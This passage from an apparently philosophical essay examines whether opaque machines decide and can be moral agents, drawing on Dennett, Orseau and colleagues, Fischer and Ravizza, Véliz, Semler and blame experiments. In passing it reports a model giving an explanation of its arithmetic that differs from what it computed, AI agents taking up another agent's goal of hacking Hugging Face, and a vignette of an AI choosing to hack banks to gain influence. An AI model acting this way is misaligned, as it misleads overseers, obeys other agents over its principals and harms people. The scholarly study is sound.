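Daniel Dennett's theory of the intentional stance helps to separate these claims. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines someone playing against a chess computer who wants to predict its next move. She could take the physical stance and use the laws of nature to trace the electrical state of every component. This would work in principle, but there are far too many components, so people mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when a computer isn't plugged in. She could instead take the design stance, ignoring the electronics and following the program's instructions. Or she could take the intentional stance, treating the computer as a rational player that knows where the pieces are and wants to win. She would then work out the best move and expect the computer to make it.

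The intentional stance takes much less work than the design stance but assumes more. Predictions from either stance fail if the machine malfunctions, but those from the intentional stance also fail if the machine is poorly designed. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, and that a human opponent therefore did best to treat them as intelligent. He called this choice of stance pragmatic. The same person can take the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it, without contradicting herself.

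We can't follow a chess computer's program, so we say that the computer "wants" to protect its queen. Psychologists have found that unpredictable gadgets encourage such talk. Dennett's 1971 definition of an intentional system requires only that attributing beliefs and desires to the computer helps somebody explain and predict what it does, so the definition leaves open whether the computer really has them.

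*Agency in Physics* (Rovelli, 2020) comes closer to the stronger claim. Rovelli, a physicist, defines an "independent agent" as a system whose internal dynamics are "too complex for us to reconstruct". If we can reconstruct them, the system is only an "internal agent". Rovelli's examples are, respectively, a man deciding whether to open a door and a computer controlling one. Rovelli says that agency is partly a way of describing events that ignores some of the physical links between them. The definition therefore suits physics, but it would be a strange test of who or what made a decision.

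### The scrambled thermostat

Suppose a thermostat's maker wants to stop competitors from copying its one-line program, so it uses software to convert the line into 50,000 lines of tangled arithmetic. Nobody can follow the new program, including the engineer who wrote the original, but it gives the same output for every reading and still turns the heat on at 18.5°C. The thermostat has become opaque, but it decides nothing that it didn't decide before.

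One could reply that this thermostat isn't opaque enough, because the tenant can still predict it from the number on the dial. (Dennett makes a similar point about alarm clocks. Almost anyone can tell when one will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.) So suppose the maker scrambles the behaviour as well. Each night the program encrypts the date with a secret key and uses the result to pick a set point between 15 and 25°C. The tenant now can't predict the temperature from any stance, but an engineer with the key can predict it for every night of the next ten years.

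By Rovelli's definitions, this thermostat controls the heating from the engineer's point of view and decides about it from the tenant's. If the engineer loses the only copy of the key, the thermostat starts deciding from everyone's point of view, although nothing inside it has changed. That is tolerable if "decides" only describes what we are leaving out of our account. It is much less tolerable if we hold whoever decided something responsible for it, because a company could then turn its products into decision-makers by losing the documentation.

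### Opaque to whom?

Dennett (1981) later faced the same difficulty in *True Believers*, which asks whether something could be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. The philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested imagining Martians who can predict people from physics alone, as engineers can predict a thermostat. If having beliefs depended on being hard to predict, people would have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

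Dennett answers that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact. Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors. They can predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone dial, but countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern, however good their physics is. On this account, we need the intentional stance because of our ignorance, but it works because the pattern is there.

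A motion planner can avoid a cyclist in various ways. An engineer who calculated every steering angle in advance, but didn't notice that they all served to avoid the cyclist, would have missed something that a passenger can see without knowing the code. An injured pedestrian has even less access to the code, which is why some product liability laws relax the burden of proof for complex products, but the pedestrian's difficulty in proving a case doesn't change what the planner did.

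Dennett's answer would attribute beliefs too freely if every successful prediction counted. He gives the example of a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and made up the belief and desire to fit. The intentional stance therefore gave us no new power to predict.

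The thermostat barely qualifies as having beliefs about heat, because its control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines adding to it: eyes that can spot shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without internal changes, and its internal states represent the room more specifically. He sees "no magic moment" at which real representation begins. Scrambling the code adds none of these connections, since the 50,000 lines could still run a water tank.

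### Putting odds on agency

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation, leaving out the design stance for simplicity. They describe a "device" by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the goal that it pursues. An observer who starts with even odds can then use Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability that the agent models, taken together, gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device models.

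For example, suppose a robot vacuum cleaner turns left or right ten times. A model on which it is trying to reach its charger gives each observed turn a probability of 0.8. The only device model treats the turns as coin tosses and gives each one 0.5. The odds in favour of an agent are

(0.8 / 0.5)¹⁰ = 1.6¹⁰ ≈ 110

so the probability that the robot is an agent is about 99%. Then a technician proposes a fixed rule, which is to turn towards the stronger infrared signal. This rule also gives each turn a probability of 0.8. If it replaces the coin tosses, the odds become (0.8 / 0.8)¹⁰ = 1, and the probability falls to 50%. The robot has done nothing new. The figure of 110 measured how much better the goal did than a poor rival, and it lasted only until somebody thought of a better one.

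More observations could show whether the robot is pursuing the goal or following the rule. If someone puts a chair in front of the charger, a robot that follows the rule will keep bumping into the chair, while one that can pursue the goal will go around it.

The length of a description matters too. In the most general version of the method, a device model starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits, so a rule ten bits longer starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. They contrast it with the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that can pick strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

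To try out the method, they moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models chose each move from the previous move and whatever was in the next cell. The agent models headed for a balloon, with occasional mistakes. The results, converted here from probabilities into approximate odds, were:

| What the triangle did | Verdict | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
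| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Made for one balloon, then switched to another | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The random path is the most relevant result for opacity because it was the hardest to predict. The agent and device models both predicted it badly, but the calculation still favoured a device. The switching path was classified as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues had allowed for changes of goal. Without that allowance, the device models explained it better. The experiments were also very small, and the researchers didn't compare the classifications with what people would say about the same paths.

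A theorem limits what any such method can establish. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every deterministic pattern of behaviour is the uniquely best one for some combination of goal and beliefs. As with the lectern, there is always a trivial combination, in which the system "believes" that behaving in any other way would remove all chance of success. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such descriptions are ever much use, but their framework can't yet rank better descriptions above worse ones. Orseau and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by allowing only four goals, which somebody had to choose.

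Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, which includes where the system's boundary lies, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices arbitrary, though they mention Dennett's test of usefulness as one way to make them. But depending on a frame is different from depending on ignorance of the mechanism, because two engineers who agree on the frame can reach the same verdict about a planner even if only one of them has read its code.

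### What an explanation can take away

In *ELIZA* (1966), Joseph Weizenbaum described a chatbot that replied by spotting keywords in what the user typed. He wrote that once someone explains such a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks he could have written it himself. Yet users still felt a sense of intimacy with the program after Weizenbaum had told them how it worked and that it understood nothing, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*.

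The users' feelings outlasted the explanation, but learning that a simple rule produced the replies did remove a good reason for thinking that ELIZA understood them. Explanations of other programs may show something quite different. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its language models wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

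This is close to what the more modest theories of action require for a decision, since the model represented two options and one of them shaped the words that led up to it. Nobody could have established that from the finished poem. A better understanding of how networks compute their outputs can therefore strengthen the case that a network decided something as well as weaken it.

Interpretability also makes a machine less opaque without changing the machine. The chess programs that baffled their designers in 1971 would be easy to trace step by step on a modern laptop, but that does not affect whether the moves they made in 1971 were decisions. The Anthropic researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the same language model can be fairly transparent to its makers on one prompt and opaque on another.

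Some tests of agency can be run only if the mechanism is visible. The test in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, for example, examines a machine's internal states instead of comparing predictions, as Orseau and colleagues do. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour can mislead, so accounts of agency should start from the mechanisms that produce it. If either is right, opacity makes it harder to find out whether a machine decided.

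We would probably still use the intentional stance even if interpretability were much better. *Math for AI safety* (2026) finds the stance increasingly useful for predicting AI agents, and cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of agents adopted the goal, supplied by another AI agent, of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Someone defending the site would want to know what the agents were trying to do, even if she could read every number in their networks.

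### Reasons as well as causes

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, proposes a test for action that behaviour can pass even when we know its mechanism. Under this test, behaviour is an action if it can be explained both by physical causes, such as brain chemistry or an algorithm, and by reasons that the agent could offer for it. A mosquito's bite has only causes, and so does a hiccup, but someone who holds her breath to stop the hiccups also has a reason.

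Hooker describes a housework robot whose owner knows its program well enough to deduce everything it does. One evening it leaves the dishes unwashed. When the owner asks why, it replies that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic has told it to stay away from water. Hooker argues that if the owner can routinely get answers like this, he can reasonably regard the robot as an agent, even though he could also have predicted its behaviour from its program. Hooker contrasts this with a later view of Dennett's, which he takes to imply that a machine is a candidate for agency only once it is too complex to explain mechanically.

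Hooker and Kim (2019) argue that a neural network's output is a cause of a robot's behaviour, not a reason for it. In their view, we can treat the behaviour as action only if the robot also produces reasons that somebody can check for coherence. Opacity therefore counts against a machine, because it keeps us from discerning those reasons.

Even a simple machine can produce a sentence with "because" in it, though. A thermostat could display the message "I turned on the heat because the room was at 18.5°C and you asked for 20°C." The message is true and coherent, but it is just a second output of the same one-line rule. Hooker and Kim can exclude this thermostat because they require an autonomous machine to form its own plans and test the reasons for them. Hooker's conversation with the robot is a weaker test, which a machine with good enough prepared explanations might pass.

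The reasons must also be the real ones. Hooker and Kim describe a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren to save time when there is no emergency. Its designer wrote a separate instruction for each route and time of day. Each instruction is so narrow that it looks harmless, since other drivers would hardly notice if every ambulance followed it. But the real reason for all of them is to move patients faster, and if every ambulance used its siren for that, drivers would stop giving way.

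We now have some evidence that a language model's explanation of its output may not describe what produced it. When the Anthropic researchers asked their model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Their trace showed that it had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. People are often wrong about how they do mental arithmetic too, and the mistake does no harm when the sum is right. A wrong explanation would matter more if a nurse asked the care home's software why it had refused her leave for a funeral, because a fluent answer about fairness wouldn't show that the software had taken the funeral into account.

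## What a machine would need to be a moral agent

Suppose an engineer could show that the care home's software took the funeral into account, giving the nurse's request 7 points and a colleague's holiday, booked a year earlier, 8. The software then selected between morally different options, using the fact that made them differ. The nurse might still doubt that the software was at fault if she thinks only a moral agent can be. In the usual sense, a moral agent can respond to moral reasons and so can be rightly blamed or praised. Some philosophers use the term much more loosely, and others think no machine could ever qualify.

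### Sources of good and evil

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, take the loosest view. They count a system as an agent if it has three properties:

1. Interactivity: the system and its surroundings act on each other.
2. Autonomy: the system can change its own state without an outside stimulus.
3. Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

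An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. It doesn't need free will, emotions or mental states.

Whether a system has these properties depends on which of its features an observer considers. Floridi and Sanders call this the level of abstraction. They illustrate it with Menace, a machine that the British researcher Donald Michie made from about 300 matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position in the game and holds coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. The operator draws a bead at random to pick the move. If the machine loses, the operator removes the beads it played, which makes those moves less likely. After a draw or a win, the operator adds more beads of the colours it played.

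Someone who watches a single game can't see Menace adapt. Over a tournament, its play improves until it stops losing, so at that level it is an agent. But someone who can see into the boxes finds a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

This resembles Rovelli's definition, under which a company could turn its products into decision-makers by losing their documentation. The consequences are milder here, because Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a harm if it is the source of that harm, but responsible only if it also had the relevant intentions. A search-and-rescue dog is the source of something good when it finds a buried skier, even if it is only playing a game. Oedipus was accountable for killing his father but not responsible, since he didn't know who the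 man was. A hospital thermostat that monitored patients and could revise its own criteria would be accountable if they became ill from the cold. It would make no sense to scold the thermostat, but the staff could correct, disconnect or delete it.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as responsible. Floridi and Sanders would point to parents, who correct small children long before the children are responsible for anything. This disagreement is mostly about a word. Accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense is close to causal responsibility. It helps engineers find the part of a system that needs changing, but it doesn't settle whether the software has wronged the nurse. Their method doesn't favour machines either, since *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences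 between computers and people.

### Guide dogs and robot nurses

*When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (Sullins, 2006) builds on this account but requires more. A robot must be autonomous in the engineer's sense that nobody directly controls it, which excludes remotely operated drones. Its behaviour must be complex enough that we have to describe it as intending good or harm. It must also be in a position of responsibility, so that we can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming it "believes" it has a duty to someone. A robot that took over a nurse's work and understood its role in a patient's care would qualify. Sullins compares such machines to guide dogs, which are praised for their good work along with their trainers.

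The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that no robot could be a moral agent. His example was PERI, a laboratory robot that can either hold a globe or drop it. PERI's program determines which it does, and PERI could surprise its programmers only if they added a random factor. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people's choices too, so this argument would also rule out people as moral agents.

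That is a fair reply to Bringsjord, but Sullins also allows the intentions and beliefs to be merely apparent. Whether a machine appears to have them depends on who is looking. A nurse who sees only the refusals may have to assume that the software thinks it owes something to the residents, while the engineer who has seen the 7 and the 8 doesn't have to assume this. Sullins says we should judge from a "reasonable" level of abstraction, which leaves open whether that is the nurse's or the engineer's.

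### The landmine in the field

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, doesn't think that apparent intentions are enough. On the traditional account, which Johnson defends, behaviour is an action that we can judge morally only if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
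3. The internal state causes this behaviour and directs it at some state of the world.
4. The behaviour has an outward effect.
5. The effect is on someone or something that it can help or harm.

A computer that sends a signal to turn off a life-support machine meets the last four conditions. In Johnson's view, it fails the first because it has no mental states and, above all, no intending to act. For example, John and Jack might have identical beliefs and desires about Mary, who is about to do something terrible, and each might have a gun within reach, but only John shoots her. Only John has the intending to act, which Johnson says comes from his freedom.

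Johnson admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. Programs that learn can be unpredictable too, but Johnson thinks we cannot know whether their unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters. That seems a good reason to suspend judgement, yet Johnson concludes that computers can never be moral agents by themselves.

The argument is more persuasive about where a machine's behaviour comes from. A landmine may kill a child many years after a battle. Nobody meant to kill the child or helped the mine to explode, but it differs from a falling rock because a designer made it to explode under pressure and soldiers buried it there. Johnson therefore treats artefacts as morally relevant parts of what people do, with designer, artefact and user acting together. The same applies to a program that plants worms in other people's computers and learns the best way into each one,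 because its designer programmed how it learns. If the designer can't foresee exactly what the program will do, that only makes it riskier to release.

Even if all of this is true of designers and users, it doesn't settle whether a machine might also be at fault. A reckless driver and the manager who told him to hurry can both be to blame for a crash.

### Recognising a reason and reacting to it

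Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Responsibility and Control*, offer a test that doesn't depend on a mysterious kind of freedom. They look at the mechanism that actually produced an action, such as a person's ordinary deliberation, and ask what the same kind of mechanism would do if the reasons were different. Even a deterministic mechanism can pass. It is "moderately reasons-responsive" if it meets two conditions:

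1. *Recognition.* In a range of possible cases where there is sufficient reason to act differently, the agent recognises that reason. The cases form a pattern that others can understand, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
2. *Reaction.* In at least one possible case of this kind, the agent acts differently for that reason.

A stricter test would require people to act differently whenever they had sufficient reason to. But then nobody would be responsible for a wrong done out of weakness, such as driving home drunk while knowing better. A looser test would require only one case in which the person recognised a reason and acted on it. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a shoplifter who would leave a coat on its hanger if taking it would ruin a shopkeeper called Margaret, but not if it would ruin a shopkeeper with any other name. He passes the looser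 test but doesn't seem responsible on that basis, because the exception for Margaret suggests he doesn't grasp why a shopkeeper's ruin is a reason not to steal.

The second condition is weak because Fischer and Ravizza think that someone who can react to one sufficient reason can react to others. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) disputes this, arguing that psychopaths recognise reasons through at least two separate systems and that the ability to react probably divides in the same way. The objection is even stronger for machines, because a program may contain code that acts on one kind of reason and none that acts on another, so reacting to one reason is poor evidence that it can react to others.

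The mechanism must also be the agent's own. According to *The Free Will Revolution*, people make a mechanism their own by acquiring certain beliefs about themselves, including beliefs about their effects on the world. Victims of covert manipulation may therefore respond well to reasons without being responsible.

### Two planners on the same road

Two motion planners can drive identically for months and still differ on this test. Imagine that path A takes 20 seconds and path B takes 35, and that each planner takes the path with the lower cost. The harm planner estimates the probability that someone will be injured and computes:

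cost = seconds + 1,000 × probability of injury

The obstacle planner has no category for people. It adds a penalty of 100 to any path with something more than 30 centimetres high on it.

If an adult is standing on path A and has a 20% chance of injury there, the harm planner gives A a cost of 220 and the obstacle planner gives it 120. Both take path B, which is clear and costs 35. As long as everything they meet is an upright person or an empty road, their records will be the same. Other things on path A would separate them:

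| On path A | Harm planner takes | Obstacle planner takes |
|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | B | B |
| Empty carton, one metre high | A | B |
| Toddler lying down, 20 cm high | B | A |

The obstacle planner drives over the toddler because it responded only to the adult's height, not to the adult's vulnerability. It could match the harm planner in every possible case only if its list of obstacles came to include exactly the things that the harm planner counts as injuries, and it would then be representing harm under the label "obstacle".

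Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. In Semler's example, Aleks is choosing between two ways home, and the quick way would injure a bystander. Aleks must notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it against the quick way, and be able to change his route because of it. The harm planner does something like all three, while the obstacle planner fails at the first.

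The harm planner treats both injuries and delays as quantities to add up. If an engineer changed the penalty for an injury from 1,000 to 0, nothing in the planner would count against the change. Semler also requires a moral agent to have moral concepts, which plausibly includes being able to tell moral rules from conventions. A planner may have one penalty for hitting a cyclist and a smaller one for crossing a solid white line, but the difference in size doesn't mean it distinguishes the first rule as a moral one. It detects facts that are moral reasons without representing them as moral reasons.

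The Tempe crash exposes a further problem with the general test. A planner might recognise pedestrians reliably at crossings but not at all elsewhere. Its overall pattern of recognition could then be understandable, and it could pass the test, even though it had no way to recognise the reason to brake that night. The same problem arises with people, since we would hesitate to blame someone for ignoring a reason they could not have recognised, however good they usually were at recognising others.

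The simpler controllers don't meet this requirement. A thermostat in a frail tenant's flat will turn on the heat when the cold endangers her, but it would do the same if she had moved out. If she fell ill and needed 23°C, it would still hold the room at 20°C. An airbag controller that keeps the bag from inflating in front of a small child is responding to the weight on the seat, and heavy shopping could have the same effect. If the temperature or weight stays the same, nothing in either controller changes when the moral reason does. A language-model agent is much harder to rule out, because it can take in almost any consideration that someone can put into words.

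### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

Véliz would exclude the language-model agent too. She argues that moral agents must act for moral reasons, that a reason has to matter to the agent who acts on it, and that nothing matters to something that can't feel pleasure or pain. In her example, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. The person's struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no idea what aching arms feel like. Its "values" could only be items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each, which is a good description of the harm planner.

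*Moral zombies* takes its title from a thought experiment about creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. If someone asks such a zombie to stop standing on their foot because it hurts, the zombie will move. Véliz doubts that it moves for that reason, since it has never felt pain. On this view, only something conscious could fully belong to Moor's category of explicit ethical agents. Véliz also cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments fluently but lack remorse and sympathy.

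Semler argues that each capacity a moral agent needs can exist without consciousness. People brake and steer without being aware of every movement. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without the belief feeling like anything. The concept of pain is a harder case, but we have a concept of other people's pain that doesn't involve feeling it. An agent with only this concept could know that causing pain is bad, that people want it to stop, and how it affects what they do. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations.

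Véliz claims that a moral agent must have felt some pain, but not every kind, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler replies that a little experience of our own explains less than it seems to. Having been sad isn't enough to understand depression, and we can see why hurting an octopus is wrong even if we can't imagine what it feels. Psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or their difficulty may be governing themselves rather than a lack of sympathy.

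However, every person in these examples has felt something, and Semler concedes that no known being has moral understanding without any consciousness. The claim that one could exist is therefore partly speculative. Véliz's argument is also incomplete, because knowing what pain feels like doesn't supply the concern for others that a moral agent needs. A sadist has that knowledge and takes the pain as a reason to continue. If the concern has to come from somewhere else, it is less clear why a machine must be able to suffer to have it.

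In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) offers a different argument against requiring consciousness. Gudmunsen argues that we are good at telling who is a moral agent but don't know who is conscious, so consciousness can't be part of what we are checking for. One objection is that we have good grounds for believing that other people are conscious. Another is that a concept can include a condition that is hard to verify. Gudmunsen responds by limiting the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is uncertain. This avoids the first objection, but it is much less obvious that we are good at recognising moral agents among animals and machines.

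Feeling is more closely connected to punishment than to recognising reasons. Véliz points out that locking up a robot wouldn't punish it if it didn't value its freedom. Semler agrees that some ways of holding people responsible, such as praise meant to make them happy, would be out of place for an agent that felt nothing, but thinks such an agent could still deserve the praise. Véliz also shares Rehak's worry that the people behind these systems could escape blame, but that doesn't affect whether a machine can respond to a moral reason.

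### Moral reasons or talk about them?

If someone tells a language-model agent that the backups it is about to delete contain a colleague's only copy of her research, the agent may well leave them alone, although nobody has changed its code. Such cases make it less clear that, as Véliz wrote in 2021, one can only program an algorithm and cannot persuade it with good reasons. Defenders of machine moral agency can say that the agent responded to a reason, while sceptics can say that the sentence was just more input and that the model has learned from human writing what usually follows such a sentence.

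Much of the defenders' evidence concerns the quality of what models write. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from a well-known newspaper column on ethics. Sceptics can accept this result, since a system that only reproduced moral talk might still give advice that people rate highly.

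The sceptics have better evidence that models' answers can change when the reasons don't. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers to realistic dilemmas with people's. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so rewording the question could flip their advice. The people in the study didn't share this bias. The researchers traced it to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, which suggests that it is a fault in particular models rather than a limit on what language models can do, and newer models may not have it.

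Fischer and Ravizza's distinction suggests a more direct test. Researchers could change the reason but barely change the wording, by telling the agent that the backups hold a "spare" copy of the research instead of the "only" copy. They could also keep the reason and change the wording, by putting the information in a file name or another language. An agent that responds to the reason should change its commands in the first case but not the second. The commands matter more here than the agent's explanations of them, which may be wrong.

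Passing this test might not be enough. Gudmunsen accepts that a machine could respond to moral reasons but argues that many machines would do so only by deferring to people's moral judgements, and so would not be responsible. People also learn morality from others, but they can usually then apply it themselves. Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills that helps distinguish understanding a moral judgement from deferring to it. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities obviously requires consciousness, and researchers can test all of them on a language model with cases that are unlikely to appear in its training data.

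Semler says simple chatbots aren't moral agents and expects real artificial ones to be difficult to build. Some systems already use moral concepts accurately, but Semler doesn't think using a concept in simple ways is enough to possess it. We can therefore learn as much from a system's failures as from its successes. A person who knows she should keep the backups may still delete them because she wants to go home, and we would blame her for it. An agent that spared the only copy when the warning was in English, but deleted it when the same warning was in Welsh, which it could translate perfectly, would be more like the shoplifter who spares only Margaret.

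## How people blame machines: the experiments

Some people who read that an agent has deleted a colleague's only copy of her research will blame the agent, and others won't. They are unlikely to check how well it understands warnings in other languages. Psychologists have studied why people differ, and their experiments are the best evidence about which features of a machine lead people to treat it as having decided something. Whether people are right to blame machines is a separate question.

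Nearly all these experiments use vignettes, short stories about a harm. Researchers write several versions of a story, usually give each to a different group, and ask everyone to rate how much blame the machine deserves. If the versions differ in only one detail and the ratings differ by more than chance would explain, that detail probably caused the difference. But the versions often differ in several details at once.

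### What the robot knows

Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, gave 347 Americans a story about a farming company, Shill & Co., that uses a robot called Jarvis to look after its potato fields. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser although it is aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser will pollute the groundwater. People fall ill in half the versions of the story.

The versions also describe three kinds of robot. The simplest Jarvis has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. The intermediate one also has concepts of pollution and human health, can talk with people, and forms hypotheses about what is in their minds. The most advanced one also has something like emotions. For example, it learns about distress from having a low battery.

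Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and were much less inclined to agree that it knew about the risk to people's health. Adding emotions made no significant difference to either rating. These participants therefore didn't seem to share Véliz's view that a moral agent must be able to feel.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that a machine has to understand other minds before people will blame it. The experiment cannot establish this, because the intermediate robot also gained two concepts and the ability to hold a conversation, and any of these could have raised the ratings. In the simplest version of the story, Jarvis is also aware of the risk of pollution but has no concept of pollution. This is slightly incoherent, and participants seem to have resolved it by doubting that Jarvis knew.

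The robot's sophistication had no significant effect on how wrong participants thought it was for Jarvis to use the fertiliser. They thought the simplest robot had done something wrong but didn't deserve much blame. Stuart and Kneer's earlier paper, *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), cites a study that may explain this. People in that study judged wrongness by consequences and prohibitions, but judged blame by an agent's thoughts, intentions and capacity to choose. Using the fertiliser risked a village's water supply, which breaks the same rule however much the robot understands.

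The ratings of wrongness and blame resemble the two readings of "moral choice". Participants would call the act wrong if it put people at risk, which matches the permissive reading. But they wanted the robot to have some grasp of the risk before they blamed it, which matches the stricter reading.

### "Autonomous robot" or "machine"

Changing a machine's label is enough to shift blame slightly. For *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote 24 short accounts of accidents, each in two versions. In one account, either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" is moving a sharp metal rod along the production line when the rod impales a car worker's shoulder. The two versions are otherwise identical. Each of 145 participants read eight accounts, four about robots and four about machines.

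On a scale from 1 to 7, participants blamed the robots 0.29 points more than the machines. They also rated the robots 0.27 points higher on agency, which covered abilities such as self-control. The difference in agency statistically accounted for about half of the difference in blame. When Dawtry and Callan repeated the experiment with 143 people, the differences were 0.35 points for blame and 0.30 for agency. Participants rated robots and machines equally low on the ability to feel, so they evidently didn't need to think a robot had feelings to blame it more.

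Some of this extra blame may only reflect a judgment that the robot caused the accident. Dawtry and Callan averaged ratings of whether the robot caused the accident, whether it was morally responsible and whether it was blameworthy. People can agree that black ice caused an accident without holding it morally responsible.

In another experiment, Dawtry and Callan left out the rating for causing the harm and changed the robot's abilities. In their scenario, an armed military robot fires during a raid in unclear circumstances, and a girl later dies of her wounds. For half of the 282 participants, the robot had better sensors, recognition and navigation, and less human oversight. Those participants gave it 3.53 points of blame out of 7, compared with 2.95 for the less capable robot. Participants may have blamed it more because it could perceive more, or because it had less human oversight.

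### Who chose the means?

Autonomy on its own has a larger effect when it changes what the people in the story do. Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Doug Gillan showed 164 people several workplace accidents involving a person and a robot, according to the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous*. Participants usually blamed the person if they were told that the person was operating the robot, but usually blamed the robot if they were told that it was autonomous and the person was only monitoring it.

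"Autonomous" is a vague word, though. A welding arm can run all night without an operator and still have nothing to decide. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested something closer to discretion by specifying whether the user or the AI system chose the goal and the method. In each version of their story, the system hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. The user may order the hacking, or may only ask the system to make money and leave the method open. In a further version, the system also chooses the goal, which is to gain influence over society. It infers that money would help and hacks the banks to get it.

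About 160 British and American participants read one of these versions and rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. In a follow-up, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. The average ratings for blame were:

| What happens | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person orders the AI to hack banks | 87 | 47 |
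| Person asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders a person to hack banks | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

When the choice of method passed from the user to the AI, blame for the AI rose by 27 points, although it did the same thing to the same banks. This is the clearest evidence that people respond to discretion. But the user also changes from a criminal into someone who made an innocent request, and the AI may simply look better next to a criminal.

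The participants didn't blame the AI any more when it chose its own goal, even though some philosophers reserve the strongest kind of free will for beings that can revise their ultimate goals. Perhaps choosing a criminal method was already enough for them to blame it.

Discretion mattered much less when people judged a human. A person who hacked banks on the AI's orders got 87 points, almost as many as one who thought of it unaided, whereas an AI that followed orders got 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human is free to depart from an instruction, so a human who follows it shares the intention behind it. If so, people always assume that a human has the discretion to refuse, but assume this of a machine only if the story gives them a reason to.

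Still, 47 points is a lot of blame for a machine that followed its instructions. Asking the same participants to rate a simple tool, such as a crowbar, would give a useful baseline.

### Learned, programmed or unpredictable

The evidence about learned policies is more indirect. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) found that consumers forgave a brand more readily for an error that harmed people if an algorithm had made the error than if a human had. They were less forgiving if the algorithm used machine learning, had human characteristics such as a name, or did a subjective or interactive task.

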